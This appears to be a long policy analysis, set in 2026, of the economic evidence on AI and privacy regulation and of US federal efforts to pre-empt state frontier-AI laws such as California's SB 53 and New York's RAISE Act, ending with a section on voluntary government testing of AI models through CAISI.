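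In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied venture capital, which is investment in young companies. They compared how the number of deals changed in the EU and the United States between January 2014 and April 2019, a method that removes trends the two regions share. According to INFORMS (2021), which publishes the journal, EU ventures got 26.1% fewer deals per month relative to American ones after GDPR. The drop was 31% for companies that relied more on data and 34% for early-stage deals. GDPR should affect data-heavy companies most, so their larger drop strengthens the case that it caused the decline.

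However, the economists had less than a year of data from after the law took effect, and the gap was larger in the first six months than in the next six. The method can also overstate Europe's loss. If an investor backs a company in Boston instead of Berlin, the EU count falls by one and the American count rises by one, so the gap grows by two. The estimate also changed after an early draft, which reported 17.6% fewer deals and 39.6% less money per deal, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*.

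Advocates sometimes overstate such findings. *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes a 26% fall in investment, but the 26.1% figure in the published study is a fall in the number of deals. ITIF also cites a cumulative gap of $1.21 trillion between American and European venture funding from 2015 to 2024, although the first three of those years came before GDPR took effect.

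Uncertainty may have been part of the problem, according to the study, since national authorities could enforce GDPR differently. A follow-up paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), found that American investors became less likely to lead funding rounds in Europe or to invest there alone. If uncertainty drives investors away, a clear rule with a single enforcer should deter less investment than a vague rule with many enforcers.

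### Rules that encourage innovation

In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules lead companies to find better ways of working, with gains that can partly or fully offset the cost of compliance. This argument, known as the Porter hypothesis, has a weak version, that regulation prompts some innovation, and a strong version, that it makes companies more competitive overall.

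*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) applies the idea to AI, citing a meta-analysis of 58 international studies as confirming that environmental regulations "consistently drive innovation rather than suppress it". That claim is too confident. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) reviews the literature and concludes that the weak version of the idea has some empirical support, while researchers still dispute the strong version. Some of the best evidence shows that carbon pricing moved patenting from combustion engines to clean technology, but an increase in clean patents does not prove that companies invented more in total.

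By analogy, requiring companies to test frontier models might lead them to develop better tests, better security and better ways to control AI systems. That would be valuable even if general progress slowed a little.

Tomić and Dragičević also did their own analysis of 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office, comparing patenting before and after three EU initiatives: GDPR, the Green Deal on climate and the AI Act. EU patenting did not fall in absolute terms after any of them, and the EU did better than the United States in green technology and AI. EU privacy patents fell relative to those of other countries, but the number of high-quality ones rose. Using 627 country-year observations, they estimated that strict regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between the EU and the United States in research spending as a share of the economy.

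These results are evidence against the view that EU rules are the main reason Europe lags, but they provide little evidence about frontier AI. Developers keep many of their methods secret instead of patenting them, and American companies built most of the leading models in the period when the EU did better on AI patents. Patent offices also publish applications about 18 months after the first filing, so the February 2026 data contain hardly any filed after the AI Act's first duties applied in February 2025. The EU also paired the Green Deal and the AI Act with large subsidies, which may have offset any harm from the rules.

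### Estimates of what AI laws cost

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, sets duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. According to interface, a European think tank, most developers of general-purpose models face basic documentation duties. Developers must meet further safety and security requirements if their models pose "systemic risk", which regulators currently identify by the computing power used in training. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the EU later revised the schedule for several high-risk duties. The commonly cited cost figures are therefore forecasts made before companies had to comply.

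*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) both give two figures for the cost of complying with the EU AI Act, up to 17% of an AI system's total cost and up to €400,000. The 17% figure comes from a 2021 study of the Act as first proposed, by Moritz Laurer and colleagues. It is a worst case for high-risk systems, not an estimate for frontier models, and it assumes the company was doing none of the required work already.

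The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates what large general-purpose model developers would spend to comply with the European Parliament's draft of the Act, the most demanding version at the time. The Future Society is a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were considering. The estimate assumes that a developer would need five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, new documentation and quality systems, and an outside evaluation that the model fails once and has to repeat. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the total was about €824,000, or 1.34% of the investment in the model. For one trained with 10²⁶ operations, it was about €1.4 million, or 0.07%.

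The percentages are low partly because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips and other hardware, which brought the investment in OpenAI's GPT-4 to €457 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses an estimate of $41 million for GPT-4's training run alone. A compliance bill of about €1 million is roughly 2.5% of that estimate, compared with 0.22% of The Future Society's figure. Neither percentage includes the cost of delaying a release or fixing a model that fails its evaluation.

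Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, estimated the cost of complying with New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, while it was still a bill. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he asked several language models to read the bill and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000.

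It is hard to know how much to trust this method. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* tried it on the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under Biden. The official estimate was 333 hours. Claude's estimate for the first year was 1,140 hours, Grok's was 380 and ChatGPT's was 280. AEI concluded that language models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than officials did, but ChatGPT's figure was below the official one. A version on the forum LessWrong, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, concedes that compliance cost estimates are "notoriously unreliable".

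Still, Rinehart opposed the bill, and his cost estimate is lower than the one from The Future Society, which supports regulation. The estimates cover different laws, but neither suggests that testing and paperwork would be a serious financial burden for a leading lab.

Broad laws can impose costs on businesses other than large AI companies. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025), Rinehart used language models to estimate that a California bill on automated decisions would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over ten years. That averages at most $600,000 a year, a small expense for OpenAI. But the bill was so broad that a state agency warned it might apply to Excel workbooks, so a very large number of ordinary businesses might have had to pay.

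### The same bill for a start-up and a leading lab

The table is based on a hypothetical law that costs every developer $1.5 million a year, close to The Future Society's figure for its largest model. The leading lab in the table spends $10 billion. In 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that training a single model would eventually cost about that much. The other spending figures are invented. The table also shows the result if the law actually costs ten times as much.

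| | Start-up | Mid-sized developer | Leading lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly spending | $10 million | $300 million | $10 billion |
| Yearly revenue | $2 million | $200 million | $8 billion |
| Share of spending, $1.5 million bill | 15% | 0.5% | 0.015% |
| Share of spending, $15 million bill | 150% | 5% | 0.15% |
| Share with a $500 million revenue threshold, $1.5 million bill | 0% | 0% | 0.015% |

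Without a threshold, the cost as a share of spending is 1,000 times higher for the start-up than for the leading lab. A threshold removes the start-up's cost and leaves the lab's unchanged. New York's final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a threshold of $500 million in revenue, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators had originally defined large developers by computing costs.

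A revenue threshold can discourage companies from growing past it, as in France. A company just below $500 million in revenue with a 20% profit margin makes about $100 million in profit. If crossing the threshold cost $1.5 million, the company would lose 1.5% of its profit. At the higher figure of $15 million, it would lose 15%. The smaller share is below the 2.6% that Aghion and colleagues estimated for French labor rules. A fixed cost also takes a smaller share of profit as the company grows. At $5 billion in revenue and the same margin, $1.5 million is 0.15% of profit. A fixed cost should therefore discourage growth less than rules whose cost rises with payroll. Legislators could reduce the jump further by phasing duties in. But a revenue threshold can miss a company that has raised billions of dollars and trains a frontier model before it sells anything.

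The table also leaves out delay, which could easily be the largest cost. If a new model would raise a lab's $20 billion yearly revenue by 10%, each week of delay costs the lab about $38 million in revenue, or 25 times the $1.5 million cost of compliance. Licensing, which can delay a release, could therefore cost far more than a reporting requirement. California's frontier AI law mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*

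### Investment and releases after AI laws

Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU and cited regulatory uncertainty, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026). It is difficult to say how much the AI Act influenced the decision, because Meta was also in a GDPR dispute at the time about training on Europeans' data, and it had an interest in blaming rules it disliked.

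*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) looked for broader effects in health care by comparing patent filings, venture funding and approvals of AI-enabled medical devices before and after the EU announced the Act. It used six years of data and found no sustained, statistically significant change, although one dataset showed a difference between the averages for EU and non-EU countries. Medical devices already needed approval before the Act, so it may have changed less for them than it would for a chatbot.

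Investors apparently expected the EU AI Act to hurt some companies more than others. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examines stock returns around the Act's proposal in April 2021. Companies with a larger EU presence and faster AI hiring earned higher returns, which company size and lobbying did not explain. The researchers suggest that experience with EU regulation had become an advantage. The finding gives some support to the argument that regulation favors established companies. However, stock prices reflect what investors expected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the comparison covers only listed companies.

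There is even less evidence on the state laws. California's took effect in January 2026, so a study of its effect on investment would have less than a year of data. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) examined a separate proposal for a state commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies. It expected the proposal to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. It also said companies might change their research or investment decisions in response, but called the effect on tax revenue uncertain.

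### What explains the American lead

Trump has attributed part of the American lead in AI to light regulation, but the timing suggests that his own policy explains little of it. In 2024, while Biden's reporting duty was in force, private AI investment in the United States was about $109 billion, roughly twelve times China's. A defender of Trump's view could fairly reply that Biden's duty was also light, and that investors have never had to worry about a federal regulator blocking a model. If the rules were light throughout, American history alone cannot show what strict rules would have done.

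Comparisons with other countries provide limited evidence. Britain, like the United States, has no general AI law, but it attracted only about $4.5 billion in AI investment in 2024. Light regulation is not enough to produce a lead like the American one, though it may contribute.

A shortage of capital probably explains more of Europe's lag than regulation does. Venture capital averages about 0.7% of the economy in the United States and 0.2% in the EU, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025). The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) recommends strengthening Europe's capital base. Clark Parsons, who heads the European Startup Network, has said that AI companies leave for San Francisco "almost weekly", but he blames access to capital more than the rules (Science|Business' *EU is 'losing the narrative battle' over AI Act, says UN adviser*).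 The GDPR research suggests that regulation may be one reason capital is scarce, so the two explanations overlap.

Investment totals also depend on very few companies. Very large deals made up about 73% of the value of global AI investment, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026). A country's total can therefore double, regardless of its laws, because one or two companies raised money there.

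Regulation's effect on talent is harder to assess. American universities and companies have attracted researchers from around the world since long before anyone proposed an AI law. However, Tomić and Dragičević found in patent records that more AI inventors moved from the United States to the EU than the other way. Those records probably miss many of the researchers who train frontier models.

The most direct explanation for the US lead over China in computing power is chips. American companies design the best AI chips, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Chinese developers would have had trouble buying them however strictly the US government regulated its own AI companies. Because the export controls are a major government intervention in the market, the computing lead is poor evidence for leaving the industry alone.

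To separate regulation from the other explanations, researchers would need cases where the rules differ but little else does. They could compare each model's release dates in the EU and the United States, before and after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The developer, chips, money and staff would be the same, so a growing delay in Europe would point to European rules. This comparison would miss models that companies never built because of regulation. To study that effect, researchers could compare investment in high-risk uses whose deadlines the EU postponed with investment in uses whose deadlines stayed the same.

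American state laws are less useful for this purpose. A developer in Texas has to follow California's law if it covers the developer's models, so, as with GDPR, there may be no unregulated group for comparison. New York's $500 million threshold would allow a comparison like the French one, but only a handful of frontier developers are near it. For computing power, changes in export policy are more informative. If Chinese developers' capacity rises when the US government loosens limits on chip sales and stalls when it tightens them, while American rules on AI models stay the same, export controls explain more of the gap than light regulation does.

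## Federal efforts to stop state AI laws

A federal policy of making no new AI rules leaves the states free to make their own. A developer normally trains one frontier model and offers it across the country. If California requires a safety report, the developer has to write one even if the other 49 states don't require it, since few companies would give up the Californian market to avoid writing a report. The strictest large state can therefore set the rule for the whole country, as California has often done with car emissions. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) counted 145 state AI laws in 2025, and reported on a complaint, made in a letter, that New York's frontier AI law had in effect made the state a national regulator.

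Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. Congress can do this expressly, by listing in a statute the kinds of state law it displaces. Courts can also find that a federal law implicitly displaces a state law if a company cannot obey both, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or if Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room. Pre-emption always requires a federal statute or a valid agency rule made under one. This makes it harder to pre-empt state laws under the light-touch policy, because an administration that avoids making AI rules has few rules for state laws to conflict with.

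### The California, New York and Colorado laws

California has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Its main law on frontier models is SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue:

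- They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it. The law defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part.
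- They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.
- They must regularly send that office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not set a minimum safety standard, so a company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. But it restores part of the reporting that ended when Trump revoked Biden's order, and it makes a company's safety promises enforceable.

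Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. The bill legislators passed in June would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to SB 53, and legislators enacted them in March 2026. Large developers will have to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

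Colorado's original 2024 AI act required companies to take reasonable care that "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or set loan terms, did not discriminate. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, companies also had to run risk management programs, assess each system's impact every year and notify the attorney general if they found discrimination. Colorado never enforced these duties. The state delayed the act to 30 June 2026, then replaced it on 14 May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027.

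The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. Companies must still keep records and tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. People who receive an adverse decision can correct wrong personal data and in some cases ask for human review. EPIC, a privacy group that wanted a stronger law, points out that the law exempts many industries and does not let individuals sue. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

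For catastrophic risk, the California and New York laws matter far more than Colorado's. The federal campaign nevertheless began with Colorado.

### The 2025 moratorium and the defense bill

House Republicans made the first attempt to pre-empt state AI laws in Trump's 2025 budget bill, which passed the House on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. One section would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It contained no federal safety rules to replace them.

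In the Senate, Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority but excludes provisions largely unrelated to the budget. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about how the ban would affect her state's law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year ban that would have spared some laws on child safety and on people's likenesses, provided they did not burden AI too heavily. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later because she thought that limit would let technology companies escape those laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the whole section, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

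Opposition had come from both parties. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress opposing the ban. Many conservatives objected to taking power from the states, and child safety groups feared losing state protections that had no federal equivalent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so quickly. The vote overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the section after the deal collapsed. Still, few senators were willing to defend a ban on state rules without federal rules to replace them.

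In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to add pre-emption to the annual defense bill. Congress passes this bill almost every year, so legislators often attach unrelated measures to it. Trump supported the idea, but many of the same opponents objected, including Republican governors and senators. By early December, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for pre-emption. Trump signed his order on 11 December.

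### What the December 2025 order could do

The president cannot block state AI laws by executive order, as Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) pointed out after several news outlets reported that Trump had done so. On 12 December, after the order, every state AI law was as binding as before. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), consists of instructions to federal officials. Trump called on Congress to create a "minimally burdensome national standard" and told officials to act against the most "onerous" state laws until it existed.

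| Part of the order | Instruction | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department task force | Challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | Set up in January; the department has since opposed a Colorado law and a Minnesota law in court |
| Commerce Department list | Publish an evaluation naming "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Deadline missed; apparently still unpublished |
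| Broadband funding | Deny leftover money to states with laws on the list | 11 March 2026 | Deadline missed; guidance still missing on 30 September |
| Other federal grants | Consider similar conditions | None | No clear public result |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after the list | The deadline depends on the missing list |
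| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when consumer protection law pre-empts state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Proposed statement in July |
| Legislative recommendation | Draft a pre-emption framework for Congress | None | Four pages in March; no statute |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) suggested that the agencies had a tough assignment because they had to quickly devise new policies that would survive in court. The White House also applied informal pressure by calling legislators in Republican states about AI bills it disliked, which Axios described as a "whack-a-mole approach". The calls need no legal authority and may have influenced some bills more than the order did, but they work best on legislators who want to stay on good terms with Trump. They are unlikely to sway legislators in California or New York.

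### The Justice Department in court

The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. Trump suggested it argue mainly that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations pre-empt it, but it can use any other ground the attorney general finds persuasive. Baker Botts, a law firm, predicted slow progress because Commerce would have to refer a law before the Justice Department could sue and seek an injunction from a court. But the order lets the task force challenge laws that are not on Commerce's list, and the Justice Department did not wait for the list.

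Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's original act on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case that month. The department's intervention was apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer (2026). According to Barnes & Thornburg's summary of the complaint, the department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorizing discrimination based on race, sex and religion. The reasoning is that a company can avoid unequal outcomes between groups only by treating people differently according to their group. The department used neither of the order's main grounds. It did not immediately respond when Axios asked whether the lawsuit was part of the task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

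Enforcement against xAI soon stopped, but lawyers give different accounts of how. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on a later motion. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April. Both accounts could be true if the court approved the parties' agreement. Colorado replaced the act less than three weeks after the reported order.

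The administration can claim some credit for Colorado replacing its AI act with a narrower law, but probably not most of it. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the act, businesses had complained about it for two years, and efforts to amend it were under way before the lawsuit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's challenge could delay the new law as well.

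In August the department supported xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. The state legislature had passed the ban almost unanimously. The department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government comment on a case without becoming a party. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department cited the December order and argued that Minnesota's definition of an intimate image was broader than the federal one. It said the ban would cover, for example, an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

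The example may show that the law needs better drafting. The department's further suggestion that excessive state measures of this kind could harm national security is much harder to accept. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, responded by citing xAI's record. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that xAI's Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children. The ban took effect on 1 August.

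Neither case concerned catastrophic risk, and the arguments in them would be of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Equal protection has no obvious bearing on a duty to publish a safety plan. To challenge those laws, the department would probably have to rely on arguments about interstate commerce or free speech.

The commerce argument comes from the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power over trade between states. It bars states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or burdening interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Trump complained in the order that some state laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

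The Supreme Court made this argument much harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the ban mainly affected farmers elsewhere, and producers said it would force changes across the national market. The Court ruled for California and rejected the idea that a state law is nearly always invalid if it controls business in other states in practice.

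SB 53 is arguably easier to defend than the pork law. Several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters in California, so the law hardly shields the state's own companies from outside competitors. A challenger could still argue that the burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with the local benefit. But the law requires documents and reports, and a court would have to weigh the cost of producing them against a reduced chance of mass casualties. Judges generally prefer to leave such comparisons to legislators.

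A free speech challenge is probably a more serious threat to state AI laws. In the order, Trump told the Commerce Department to identify laws that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because the reports forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A developer could make the same argument against having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. California could reply that test results and security measures are facts about a product, which governments often require companies to disclose. Courts have not settled whether AI safety disclosures are more like the social media reports or ordinary product disclosures.

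In November 2026 the Justice Department formed another AI task force. It coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

### The missing list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department's list of state AI laws was supposed to guide much of the rest of the federal campaign against such laws. It had to include, at a minimum, laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" or that unconstitutionally compel disclosure. In the spring, the law firm Proskauer noted that Commerce had published neither the list nor the broadband notice, more than a month after both were due. Commerce does not seem to have published the list since.

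Politics may explain part of the delay. Every state considered AI legislation in 2025, so a strict definition of "onerous" would have hurt Republican states too. The policy analyst Blair Levin expected "considerable pressure" from both red and blue states over the definition, Fierce Network reported. But in a letter published by Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, some members of Congress urged Commerce to evaluate state laws carefully and warned that a patchwork of them could cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

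The broadband money comes from a $42.45 billion program that Congress created in 2021. States plan to spend about $18.2 billion of it on building networks, which leaves an estimated $22.5 billion, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026). Other estimates are closer to $21 billion. Under the order, states with laws on Commerce's list would lose access to leftover money for purposes other than building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

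On 3 September Commerce invited states to apply for more construction money and left other uses to later guidance (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). At the end of that month a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for the guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). If the threat contributed to the delay, it held up money for every state, including those with no AI law that Trump would dislike. California accepted its broadband funding in November but disputed some White House conditions. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) describes a disagreement over the state's telecommunications rules in which AI played no visible part.

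If Commerce issues the AI condition, states will have good grounds to challenge it. The Supreme Court allows Congress to attach conditions to grants if the conditions are clear in advance, relate to the purpose of the spending and are not coercive. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, partly because young drunk drivers endanger the roads.

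The link between AI laws and broadband is much weaker. Trump seems to have anticipated this objection, because he told Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten the broadband program. The condition would also come late, since 54 states and territories had signed their grant agreements by about September. The states' strongest argument is that Congress never imposed the condition, which does not appear in the 2021 statute. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without authorization from Congress.

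A claim of coercion would be weaker. The $21 billion is a one-time sum that averages $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories. When the court found coercion in 2012, states stood to lose all their federal Medicaid money, which made up more than 10% of a typical state's budget.

Trump also asked agencies to consider denying other discretionary grants to states with conflicting AI laws, unless those states signed an agreement not to enforce the laws while receiving the money. This could eventually put far more money at stake than the broadband funding, but similar legal limits apply.

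### The two commissions

The order directed the FCC, which regulates telecommunications, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would pre-empt conflicting state laws. This may be the most interesting part of the order for safety, because a good national standard could give the federal government the information that California now collects and give developers one set of reporting requirements. But it would also be a new federal rule on AI companies, which the administration says it wants to avoid.

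The FCC probably lacks the authority to pre-empt state AI laws. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* argues that the agency has never claimed authority over AI and that nothing in the Communications Act appears relevant. In a 2019 net neutrality case, a federal appeals court held that the FCC cannot pre-empt state law where it has no power to regulate. The agency had asked about state AI laws in an earlier inquiry on building wired networks. Attorneys general from 23 jurisdictions replied that none of their AI laws was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, told Congress that the agency would start a proceeding on the issue and said "we're open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported.

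The FTC has clearer authority over AI companies, because it can act against deceptive business practices in most industries. In July 2026 it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC argues that users expect an AI system to pursue accuracy and their own goals, so a company that secretly trains the system to pursue an ideological goal deceives them. If a state law requires such a distortion, in the FTC's view, the federal ban on deception implicitly pre-empts that law. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's act as its example of such a law.

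The argument is weakest in its use of the word "secretly", because a company can comply with a state law and tell its users so, in which case nobody is deceived and the two laws do not conflict. EPIC (2026) told the FTC it was false to suggest that companies may deceive people by obeying state AI laws. The FTC could reply that pressure from state law makes hidden distortion more likely, and that a disclosure buried in the terms of service does not change what users expect. That might justify action against a particular company, but it is a weak basis for setting aside a whole statute. Courts also do not have to accept the view of pre-emption in a policy statement.

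Even if courts accepted the theory, it would hardly affect the frontier AI laws, because publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident does not change a model's answers.

### The recommendation to Congress

The order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House published in March 2026. Axios described the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. Trump had already excluded several subjects from pre-emption: child safety, most rules on data centers and computing infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposal to Congress and do not restrict the Justice Department, so it could oppose Minnesota's law even though nudification tools are also used on pictures of children.

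Some state officials support federal AI rules. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). A bipartisan House draft would impose federal duties on catastrophic risk and, in exchange, bar state laws aimed at model development for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Democratic victories in the November midterms may improve the chances of a federal standard, but Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

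### The cost of fifty regimes

Defenders of pre-emption argue that fifty sets of rules would cost far more than one, especially for start-ups. The difference depends on how much the rules overlap. Suppose a developer spends $300 million a year, and complying with one state's law costs it $1.5 million a year. If each of the other 49 states copied that law with small changes that added 10% of that cost, the total would be $8.85 million, or about 3% of the developer's spending. If all fifty laws required entirely separate work, the total would be $75 million, or 25%.

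The frontier laws are currently much closer to the first case. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and a developer can generally meet both states' deadlines for reporting incidents by meeting the shorter one. Both laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from their main duties, so the burden on start-ups is a poor argument against them. Data-breach laws are a rough precedent. Since 2018 all fifty states have had their own laws on notifying people whose data has leaked, and companies cope, though they pay lawyers to track the differences.

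The argument for blocking state laws is stronger for laws about what a model may output or how businesses may use it. One state could forbid an answer that another requires, and a single model could not easily satisfy both. These laws also reach many small companies that merely use AI. Another objection is that Texans cannot vote out the California legislators whose rules shape the models they use. Congress could address all these problems with a national standard. National security agencies also know about some threats that no state can assess.

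But that argument supports replacing state laws with a federal one. Pre-emption without a federal standard would save companies the cost of complying, but it would also remove the main binding US rules on catastrophic risk. States such as California, which sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, could also lose some of their power to act.

States have kept regulating AI without waiting for Congress. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that six months after the December order, states were increasingly regulating AI, including what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Their bills were narrower than before, which Levy attributes largely to governors who had vetoed or derailed broader bills as too hard on the industry. Governors of both parties have thus limited state AI laws in ways that the order has not done in the year since it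 was issued.

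## Voluntary government testing of AI models before release

California's frontier AI law requires developers to describe their safety tests, but not to let anyone else test their models. No federal law requires outside testing either, and the federal government runs its own tests with developers' permission. Until 2026, CAISI, a small civilian office in the Commerce Department, did most of this testing. In June 2026, Trump ordered a second program, which covers only hacking ability and gives the main decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency.

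### CAISI and its agreements with developers

CAISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST writes technical standards and does not regulate companies, so the institute could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024.

In February 2025 the Trump administration targeted the institute in mass firings of probationary employees, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), and its staff were not invited to that month's AI summit in Paris. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*,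 2026). The renamed center was to help American AI companies innovate while keeping their systems secure. Commerce told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign models.

The center was renamed, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with it who said it had kept testing frontier models as it did under Biden. The center's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

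CAISI is very small for its task. In 2026 it had about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. According to Transformer, CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, had almost six times the budget and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) counts only the $10 million from Congress and puts the budget ratio at about eight to one.

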